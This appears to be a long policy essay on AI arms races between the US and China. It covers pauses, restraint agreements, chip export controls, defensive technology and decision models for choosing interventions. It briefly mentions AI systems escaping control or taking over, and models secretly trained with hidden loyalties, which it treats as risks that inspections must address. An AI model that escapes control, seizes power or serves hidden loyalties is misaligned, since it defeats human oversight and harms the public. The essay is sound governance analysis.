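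Amodei and the AI Futures Project mainly disagree about how soon the US should seek such an agreement. Amodei says a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level will take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter, so a US slowdown alone can't provide enough time. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible, try very hard to negotiate with China, and resume as slowly as it safely could if the talks failed.

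If competition never ends, Lifland's argument is stronger, because the pressure to cut corners returns with every new model, while a country can give up a lead of six to twelve months only once. Building AI first also matters less if the lead doesn't last, although a country could still do a lot of damage with a temporary one. The White House has taken one small practical step, which Amodei praises, by setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline doesn't slow anyone down, but without something like it, an accident could be mistaken for an attack.

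### The case for restraint and its risks

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, examines the general case for slowing down in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026). He describes restraint as one of three things that make AI development safer, along with progress in safety research and the ability to tell how dangerous a system is. Restraint provides time for the other two. Safety research takes time even if AI systems do most of it.

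Carlsmith distinguishes having the option to slow down from using it. He calls creating the option "building the brakes", and thinks the case for it is quite strong even for people who doubt that a slowdown is needed now. In their statement, the employees ask for the same thing. A government could, for example, register large data centres and train inspectors without limiting anyone's research. If evidence of danger appeared, the government could act in weeks instead of years.

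An international agreement to restrain AI development could simply halt progress, which Carlsmith calls "red-lighting". A more ambitious agreement would allow safety research during the halt and approve further development once it was safe enough, which he calls "green-lighting". A halt alone is easier to design, but if it can't last long, the parties will soon have to decide what happens next.

A halt may not last long because algorithms are harder to control than chips. Suppose a country hides chips with 1% of the computing power needed to train a dangerous model. If better algorithms cut the power needed by a factor of three each year, the hidden chips will be enough after about four years. If the agreement slows that improvement to a factor of 1.5 a year, they will be enough after about eleven. A lasting agreement would have to slow research as well as hardware, which is hard because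 researchers can test ideas on small numbers of chips and easily hide their notes.

Countries might have to share algorithms and other secrets to get new systems approved, because examiners have to understand a model to judge whether it is safe. Carlsmith thinks governments would find this hard to accept, and that it would tend to centralise AI development. An examining body that had seen every country's best ideas might be able to build a better model than any single country could. If it also controlled the chips, it would be close to a hegemon, even in a world where nobody could otherwise have become one.

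Carlsmith's two main worries about restraint are that it will concentrate power and that careful countries will unwisely give ground to authoritarian ones. He also mentions the danger of a political backlash against clumsy rules, and of an "overhang", in which unused progress builds up during a slowdown and then reaches an unprepared society all at once. He is fairly pessimistic about domestic regulation, and more so about international agreements.

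The danger from the enforcer is the most serious of these if competition would otherwise continue, because the agreement would have to be permanent. Dividing the enforcer's work could reduce the danger. Inspectors could count chips and report only whether a country was above its limit. A separate panel with no computing power of its own could review safety, and neither body would be allowed to train models. This division would slow approvals, and countries in a hurry would complain. But delay matters less here than in most institutions, since the agreement is meant to slow AI development.

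### Defences that need no agreement

A country can improve its defences without anyone's permission, so defensive technology is especially useful where agreements are weak. It also reduces how much rivals have to give up to survive.

Suppose a country produces 100 units a year and each rival spends 10 on ways to attack it. If half a unit of defence stops one unit of attack, the country needs 5 units to hold off one rival and 25 to hold off five acting together. If it takes three units of defence to stop one unit of attack, the country needs 30 units for one rival and 150 for five, which is more than it produces. So in a world with several strong powers, the amount of defence needed to stop an attack may determine whether any of them has resources left for anything but arms.

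Useful projects include software with a mathematical proof that certain attacks can't work, early warning systems for new diseases, better air filtering in public buildings, and stockpiles of protective equipment. Software fixes must also reach users quickly, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. A waiting period could help with this if defenders had access to the new model while its makers could not yet use it to build the next one.

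Some defences, such as missile shields, make rivals less safe, but vaccines, air filters and secure hospital computers give an attacker much less help. Governments that want to slow a race should therefore spend first on these civilian protections and share them with rivals, since an epidemic that starts in one country rarely stays there.

### Bargains between AI powers

Wars destroy resources, so two rivals should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose A and B both want something worth 100. A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 15 by fighting. On average, A would end up with 45 and B with 25. Any division that gives A between 45 and 75 is better for both than war.

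Rapid change makes such a settlement hard to keep. If A will soon have a 90% chance of winning, B's expected result from a later war is −5, so B would be better off not resisting even if A took everything. B can expect 25 from fighting now, so it may attack unless A gives it at least that much in a form that A can't take back later. Slower change makes a peaceful bargain easier. If A's chance will rise only to 65%, B can still expect 20 from a later war, so an early transfer of 5 is enough.

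AI might also make promises between countries more believable. Two countries could train a system together, inspect it at every stage, and give it control over something they both need, such as the sensors that monitor their data centres. Neither country could change the system alone. However, each would have to be sure that the other had not secretly trained the system to favour its own side, and current methods can't reliably rule that out. Until they can, simpler arrangements are safer, such as exchanging inspectors or placing chips where either side could shut them down.

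The parties would also need a rule about threats. An AI power that won concessions by threatening something its rivals cared about would have a reason to do it again, and others might copy it. A treaty could forbid concessions to anyone who made such threats. That rule would be hard to follow in an emergency, when giving in might save many lives, so the parties would have to agree on it before the first threat.

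### Dividing space before anyone reaches it

In Hanson's model of space colonisation, competition is extreme because nobody enforces property rights in empty places. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries from claiming territory in space, but it doesn't clearly settle who owns what a company extracts there. A 2015 US law lets American citizens own resources they obtain from asteroids. The 1979 Moon Agreement called for an international system to govern such resources, but few countries joined, and none were leading space powers.

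Suppose two powers can each claim half of a region worth 100. If each spends 40 racing to get there first and they tie, each gains a net 10. If they agree on the division beforehand, each gains 50. A ten-year moratorium would lose them very little, since ten years is a billionth of a journey lasting ten billion years. They could use that time to agree on shares or to decide that some regions should remain empty.

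They would have to agree before anyone launched, because nobody could recall the probes afterwards. Inspectors could probably detect preparations for a large launch, which would need enormous amounts of energy, but a small self-copying probe might be easier to hide. A rule for nearby space is more urgent, because without one somebody might still gain permanent dominance by the route through space that Forethought describes.

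### Keeping people's influence without their labour

Kulveit and colleagues warn that even peaceful competition could leave most people powerless once companies and governments no longer need their work. One remedy is to give citizens an income from AI. Alaska has invested part of its oil revenue in a public fund since the 1970s and has paid residents an annual dividend from the fund since 1982. If wages fell from 60% of national income to 5%, and the rest went to owners of machines and other property, a public fund that owned a fifth of that property would receive 19% of national income.

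A dividend alone doesn't give people power, because a government that no longer needed them could reduce it. They also need control over something the government can't do without. After 1689, the English Parliament allowed the king a peacetime army only under laws that expired after about a year, so he had to keep asking for its consent. A country could similarly build the AI systems that run its police, army or tax office to stop working unless an elected legislature renewed their authority. The builders would have to make sure that no official could secretly remove this limit.

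People may also need AI systems that represent them. Few citizens have time to read a government budget, but an AI assistant could read it, explain how it affects them and help them organise with others. This would work only if the assistant served its user's interests rather than those of the company that made it. Citizens would therefore need a choice of providers and a right to have their assistants independently tested.

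Competition can undermine all these protections. A country that pays generous dividends has less to invest, and one that requires people to approve important decisions will be slower than one that doesn't. The remedy is a common minimum, so that no country gains by weakening its own protections. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large companies, to stop countries from undercutting each other. The US later negotiated an exemption for its own companies from the main parts of the system. Countries can agree on a common minimum, then, but a powerful country can weaken it, and the same would probably happen to an agreement on dividends or human approval.

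Workers still have influence because they can strike and because governments depend on taxes from their wages. A constitutional right to a share of AI income would be much easier to win now than after workers lose that influence.

### How many parties there should be

If no one can dominate, spreading power out isn't needed to prevent hegemony, but it can still help people find and correct mistakes. Suppose five countries try different ways of regulating AI and each has a 30% chance of finding one that works well. The chance that at least one succeeds is 83%, and the others can copy it. With a single set of rules for the whole world, the chance is 30%. This benefit depends on a failure in one country not ruining the others, and on the successful rules not putting a country that adopts them at a disadvantage.

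Several powers can also check one another. A country that suspects a rival of hiding chips will look harder for them than an official at a distant agency would. Journalists, courts and competing companies can do the same within a country.

But every additional party makes an agreement more fragile. If each party has a 95% chance of complying in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that all comply is 90% with two parties, 77% with five and 36% with twenty. Negotiations also take longer, and a single reluctant party can hold out for better terms. Amodei describes a more hopeful process he calls a "race to the top", in which a company adopts a safety practice and competitors copy it to attract staff. He encourages new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. More competitors could spread such practices further. But Mowshowitz objects that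 Anthropic also encourages others to race to superintelligence. The process also seems better suited to spreading practices that help with recruitment than to slowing development, which costs a company sales.

These effects needn't conflict if few actors can train the most dangerous systems but many people can use AI. An agreement on pace becomes fragile when many actors can train those systems. Error correction mostly requires many people who can use AI, criticise it, vote on its rules and choose between providers. A few closely inspected developers could serve billions of users. Open-weight releases would fit this arrangement as long as the models were well behind the frontier and defenders had already dealt with the dangers those models posed.

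Controls on advanced chips already limit the number of frontier developers, but the US uses them to stay ahead of China. China would have little reason to accept them in a lasting agreement unless they also restricted American companies.

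## Choosing interventions without knowing the outcome

Governments have to choose among these measures before anyone knows whether hegemony or competition is the stronger tendency. They can still work out how confident they would need to be in either answer to prefer one measure over another.

### A break-even probability

Let p be the probability that hegemony is the default, meaning the outcome AI development would tend towards if nobody took the measure in question. With probability 1 − p, the default is runaway competition. Then

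value of a measure = p × (its effect if hegemony is the default) + (1 − p) × (its effect if competition is).

All the effects below are illustrative. Suppose a pluralism measure, such as subsidised chips for smaller developers, is worth +4 if hegemony is the default, because the leader then faces stronger rivals. It is worth −2 if competition is the default, because it adds competitors to the race. If p is the probability that hegemony is the default, the measure's expected value is 6p − 2, which is positive only if p is above 1/3.

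A measure that slows the whole race might be worth +1 if hegemony is the default and +4 if competition is. Its expected value is 4 − 3p, which is positive for any p. The pluralism measure beats it only if p is above 2/3. If p is between 1/3 and 2/3, the pluralism measure is better than doing nothing, but slowing the race is a better use of the same money and political effort.

The two imaginary forecasters described earlier both gave a 23% chance to rule by a few people, but they would disagree about what to do. With peaceful cooperation excluded, p is 69% for the first and 32% for the second. The first would rank the pluralism measure highest, while the second would expect it to do harm.

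The ranking also depends on how bad each outcome is. Someone who thinks hegemony is twice as bad as assumed here would double both effects in the hegemony case, to +8 and +2, and would then rank the pluralism measure first at any p above 1/2.

### Strong tendencies and shifting odds

The pluralism measure's +4 depends on spreading capability being able to stop a leader. If the chance of that is only one in four, the expected benefit falls to +1, while the harm in the competitive case stays at −2. The measure then helps only if p is above 2/3, and it never beats the slowing measure. If competitive pressure would instead break three out of four slowing agreements, the slowing measure's +4 falls to +1, and the pluralism measure ranks first once p is above 1/2.

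Evidence that hegemony is more likely doesn't always strengthen the case for trying to prevent it. For example, evidence that leads grow quickly whatever rivals do raises the probability of hegemony but lowers the benefit of trying to prevent it.

A measure can also change p for the next decision. When p is 0.7, the pluralism measure is worth 2.2 and the slowing measure 1.9, so a government would start with pluralism. If that lowers p to 0.6, a second pluralism measure is worth 1.6 and the slowing measure 2.2, so the government should switch. This suggests that a mixture of measures would do better than pursuing a single policy as far as possible.

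Beliefs about p can also change it. A US government that overestimates China's ambitions could provoke China into competing. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and warn that American talk of a race could push it into one.

### When one outcome leads to the other

Hegemony and competition can each give way to the other. A race may produce a winner, and a hegemon may break up, as Alexander the Great's empire did when his generals fought over it after his death.

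Suppose that each year competition has a 2% chance of ending in hegemony, and hegemony has a 1% chance of breaking up. Over the very long run, the world would spend two-thirds of its time under a hegemon, whichever outcome came first. If AI makes the hegemon's rule permanent, the chance of breaking up falls to zero. The chance that a hegemon has taken over is then 64% after fifty years and keeps rising towards 100%.

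The right p therefore depends on how long a measure lasts. A three-year policy on chips depends on the odds for the next few years, which may favour competition, while permanent rules for military AI depend on the odds for the next century, which may favour hegemony even if today's leads are small. Measures that keep a hegemon's rule from becoming permanent are also valuable in the long run, even if competition comes first.

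In *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz considers what would happen if the US raced for a decisive advantage that turned out to be unattainable. If China kept pace, the two could end up in a standoff like the Cold War, but with more powerful weapons. If the US got ahead, it might still be unable to impose its will without unacceptable losses. Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the US failed despite being far stronger than its opponents.

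The US could also let its lead lapse without using it. It didn't attack the Soviet Union in the 1950s or North Korea in the early 2000s to stop them catching up. Mateusz argues that people who want a race rarely explain what the US would do with a lead that wasn't decisive. A dangerous race could then produce only a short American lead, followed by more competition. So even if p is low, much of the danger remains if governments believe it is high and race.

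A low chance of one country dominating the others also doesn't rule out domination by an AI. Mateusz notes that an AI might be able to take over or badly destabilise the world even if no government could reliably use it to defeat a rival.

### Export controls on chips

Export controls are a good test of the model because they lengthen a lead, which can help or harm. Suppose capability doubles every three months in two countries, one of which is six months behind the other. If controls stretch the follower's doubling time to four months, then after a year it is nine months behind, and the leader's advantage has grown from 4-fold to 8-fold.

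The leader could spend the extra three months on safety and still be six months ahead. It could also use them to become dominant. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, if the follower needs two months to prepare a defence, the leader's attack can now take up to eleven months instead of eight.

Suppose controls are worth +2 if competition is the default, because they give the leader room to be careful, and −3 if hegemony is the default, because they speed up the leader's victory. With these values, controls help only if p is below 40%. If the leader has committed to spending the extra time on safety, and inspectors can check that it does, the −3 might become −1. Controls would then help at any p below 67%. An official who mainly fears Chinese hegemony might replace the −3 with a positive number, since controls also affect who becomes the hegemon.

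American policy has changed direction several times. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describe these changes. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) covers the controls on AI models themselves.

| Date | US policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Exporters need licences to send advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China |
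| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets up worldwide licensing for chips and the first controls on model weights |
| May 2025 | The new administration announces that it won't enforce the rule |
| December 2025 | President Trump allows Nvidia to sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US |
| January 2026 | Officials start to review applications for such sales case by case |
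| June 2026 | Anthropic needs a licence to give any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models, until the government eases the rule |
| November 2026 | A new rule restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips |

The January 2026 rule limits shipments of each chip to China and Macau to half the number shipped to American customers, so Chinese buyers can get at most a third of the two countries' combined total (Federal Register, 2026). Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of controls on chips like the H200 as a sign that the US hasn't consistently been racing. That evidence is weaker now, because the US tightened its controls in November, the month after they published their paper.

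The November rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million points of processing performance, equal to about 760 H100 chips at about 15,800 points each. Chinese companies were expected to rent the equivalent of about a million H100s abroad in 2026. Data centres that already provide them with computing power above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", but the government is taking comments on the rule until 19 January.

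The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts companies based in the US. It therefore gives American cloud providers an advantage over local ones in those countries, as well as lengthening the American lead over China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that runs the controls, says the rule is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around existing restrictions. Its announcement, BIS (2026), doesn't mention using a longer lead to work on safety. Without a commitment to do so, the −3 in the example is a better guess than the −1.

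### Whether the controls work

Controls have made AI development in China more expensive and less predictable, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). Chinese companies have responded with chips that comply with the rules, models that need less computing power, and better software. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) adds that chip controls may slow the training of future models but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing the weights of a model it has already trained.

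Many restricted chips also reach China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that China has received restricted Nvidia chips that draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. That is about a million H100s, assuming each chip draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. Part of the paper's public evidence is that China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so the gap suggests that most of the servers pass through other countries.

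Some of those servers are ordinary ones that anyone may sell to China. But the average price of those coming through Indonesia and Malaysia was between $350,000 and $450,000, which suggests that many contain AI chips. Nanos and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, a company that sells supply-chain data, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. They also point out that a gap remains, because Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the US and use them from abroad.

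If the controls lose half their effect to leakage, both the +2 and the −3 are halved, and the break-even p stays at 40%. But other harms remain, such as Chinese distrust and the push to build a rival chip industry. If these subtract 0.5 whatever the default is, fully effective controls help only when p is below 30%, and half-effective controls help only when p is below 20%.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a game-theoretic model in which very strict chip controls speed up a rival's innovation and very loose ones allow constant evasion, so stricter controls aren't necessarily better. According to the paper, chip controls will work only while a few countries dominate advanced chipmaking, and China is spending heavily to end that dominance. If that period is short, the US has limited time to trade its control over chips for something that will outlast it, such as an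 inspection agreement.

A lead gained through controls at least doesn't require the leader to abandon its own safeguards. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that giving up safety oversight to stay ahead means accepting permanent risks for temporary benefits. The paper concedes that this could be rational if a year's lead brought decisive security benefits, but argues that the evidence suggests otherwise.

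### Whether slowing the race helps either way

The slowing measure in the example is worth taking at any p because both of its effects are positive. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives reasons to think this holds even if one expects the winner to dominate. The usual case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that countries understand this and put their own survival first. The paper argues that these assumptions also make a race extremely dangerous.

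If a rival's project threatens a country's survival, it may be rational for that country to attack the project before it succeeds. A racing country could avoid an attack if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, but then it would have no reason to race against them. It could try to hide its project, but the project's size would make that hard. Its rivals might also choose not to attack because they expected to win, but the race would then be so close that nobody had time for safety.

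A decisive advantage would probably also require very rapid progress, since gradual progress would give others time to catch up or intervene. That speed would leave little time to learn how to control the AI. And if the country did keep control, the few people in charge of the project would have the same advantage over their own country's institutions as over foreign armies.

Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They reject former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that the US should race to build a "healthy lead", part of which it could later give up to work on safety. His plan works only if China doesn't attack while the lead is growing and if the American government then wants to give up some of it for safety. They see little sign that the current government does.

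Mateusz's argument covers the opposite case, in which no one can gain a decisive advantage but a race still brings many of the same dangers. Together, these arguments support slowing down whether p is high or low, but only if both sides can do it.

Katzke and Futerman think they can, because they see the race as a "trust dilemma", in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does. In one of their examples, the US thinks a superintelligence it built would have a 10% chance of escaping control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own. So the US goes ahead. If an agreement brought the chance of China building one below 10%, the US would do better to hold back, so verification wouldn't have to be perfect.

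The trust a country needs before it holds back depends on how much it prefers mutual restraint to racing alone. Suppose that holding back while a rival races leaves a country 1 unit worse off than if both race. If mutual restraint is better than racing alone by 4 units, the country needs to be only 20% sure that its rival will hold back. If mutual restraint is better by just 0.1 units, it needs to be 91% sure. A government that thinks it could win safely would therefore demand very reliable inspections, even if it slightly preferred mutual restraint.

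Katzke and Futerman also expect a superintelligence project to be easier to inspect than AI in general. Armies and businesses use ordinary AI so widely that checking all of it would expose too many secrets, but a superintelligence project would need the very largest data centres. They add that the US could give up such a project and still seek a general technological lead. The line between a superintelligence project and ordinary AI looks less clear now that the most capable models are also commercial products. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that it would become even less clear if developers could spread training over many sites or needed less computing power.

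### Who slows down

A slowdown that covers only one side shifts power to the other. Suppose again that capability doubles every three months and the follower is six months behind, so the leader starts with a 4-fold advantage. Suppose also that a slowdown lengthens the doubling time to six months for whoever it covers.

| Who slows down | Leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's after one year |
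|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 |
| Both | 4 |
| Only the leader | 1 |
| Only the follower | 16 |

If only the leader slows down, the follower catches up within a year. This mainly spreads power, making hegemony by the original leader less likely, but in one of Gan's simulations it also made a catastrophe more likely. If only the follower slows down, as under chip controls, the leader gets much closer to dominance, which mainly concentrates power. Supporters may describe either policy as slowing the race, even though the two have opposite effects on how power is distributed.

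Even an equal slowdown can favour the leader. The ratio stays at 4, but the follower now needs twelve months instead of six to reach the leader's present level. Suppose that, however fast AI is improving, the leader needs ten months to prepare an attack, and the follower needs two months to build a defence once it reaches that level. Without the slowdown, the follower would have its defence ready after eight months and survive. With it, the follower would need fourteen months, so the leader could attack first. An agreement on pace should therefore also limit preparations for attack, or let the follower build its defences before the slowdown begins.

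The claim that slowing the race is good under either outcome holds up fairly well for a slowdown that covers both sides and includes such protections, but not for every policy that slows someone down.

### Measures that hold up across the range

Some measures do reasonably well whatever p is. The last row of this table combines sharing safety research with inspecting models for hidden loyalties. All values in the table are illustrative.

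| Measure | If hegemony is the default | If competition is the default | Helps if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread capability | +4 | −2 | p is above 1/3 |
| Chip controls alone | −3 | +2 | p is below 2/5 |
| Chip controls with the extra time committed to safety | −1 | +2 | p is below 2/3 |
| Slow both sides | +1 | +4 | always |
| Share safety research and inspect models | +2.5 | +2.5 | always |

With these numbers, slowing both sides ranks first if p is below 1/2, and spreading capability ranks first if p is above 3/4. In between, the measure in the last row ranks first, although it is never the best choice for someone sure of the default.

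Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing solutions to the alignment problem, because no country gains from its rival losing control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the US gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A country can likewise share safety research without waiting for a treaty. Rendall and colleagues also suggest bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety. They think such cooperation might succeed even if limits on development fail.

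But alignment research can also help a would-be dictator, so the last row includes inspections for hidden loyalties. Civilian defences are also useful at any p, because they protect people from rogue users, rival states and a would-be hegemon.

A measure can be robust to one kind of uncertainty and not to another. *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025), by an Atlantic Council researcher, compares American strategies for three cases: AGI arrives soon, AI spreads gradually through the economy, or the technology disappoints. It recommends closer cooperation between AI companies and the security services in all three. That may be good advice for competing with China however fast AI progresses, but it would also bring a head of government closer to the companies whose AI could support a coup. Someone worried about hegemony would want independent oversight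 in place before that cooperation deepened.

Webster's broader advice is to prepare for gradual change while keeping the ability to speed up or scale back. He advised this partly because AGI seemed unlikely in the near term, and progress since August 2025 has weakened that reason. Flexibility is still valuable, which is a reason to prefer measures that a government can undo. For example, the US has tightened and loosened its chip controls within months, but nobody can recall model weights once people have downloaded them.

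### Evidence that would change the choice

Better evidence about p is most valuable when the choice between measures is close. When p is 1/2, slowing the race is the better of the first two measures and is worth 2.5. A government that knew the default outcome for certain could choose a measure worth 4 in either case, so perfect knowledge would be worth 1.5.

Real evidence will be less clear. Suppose auditors look for a sign, such as a leader keeping its best models secret for longer, that appears 80% of the time if hegemony is the default and 20% of the time if competition is. If they find it, p rises from 50% to 80%, and the government should switch from slowing the race to spreading capability. If they don't, p falls to 20%, and it should stick with slowing the race. Using the audit to decide raises the expected value from 2.5 to 3.1. But if waiting for the auditors reduced the value of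 either measure by a fifth, the expected value would be only 2.48, slightly less than the 2.5 from acting now. The government should then slow the race immediately and be ready to change course.

The November chip rule will provide some evidence about export controls. If officials enforce it and Chinese models stay only a few months behind on private tests, then copying and efficient software can make up for a large loss of computing power. That would lower the estimate of p and weaken the case both for and against the controls. If the lag grows steadily, tying the controls to a commitment on safety will become more urgent. The results may take a year or more to appear, because Chinese companies can keep using the chips they already have.

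China's response will also matter. Rendall and colleagues note that neither country yet has the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. If China moved its best researchers into a secret state project, the case for slowing both sides would strengthen, but an agreement would be harder to reach.

The most important evidence would be about how quickly AI can turn a lead into power. Mateusz points out that Stuxnet, the cyberattack that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, took several years to prepare, and that much of the work was gathering intelligence and arranging access, which is harder to automate than writing code. If an AI could do all of this work in weeks against a well-defended target, a lead of a few months might be decisive, and p would be much higher than the current gap between models suggests.
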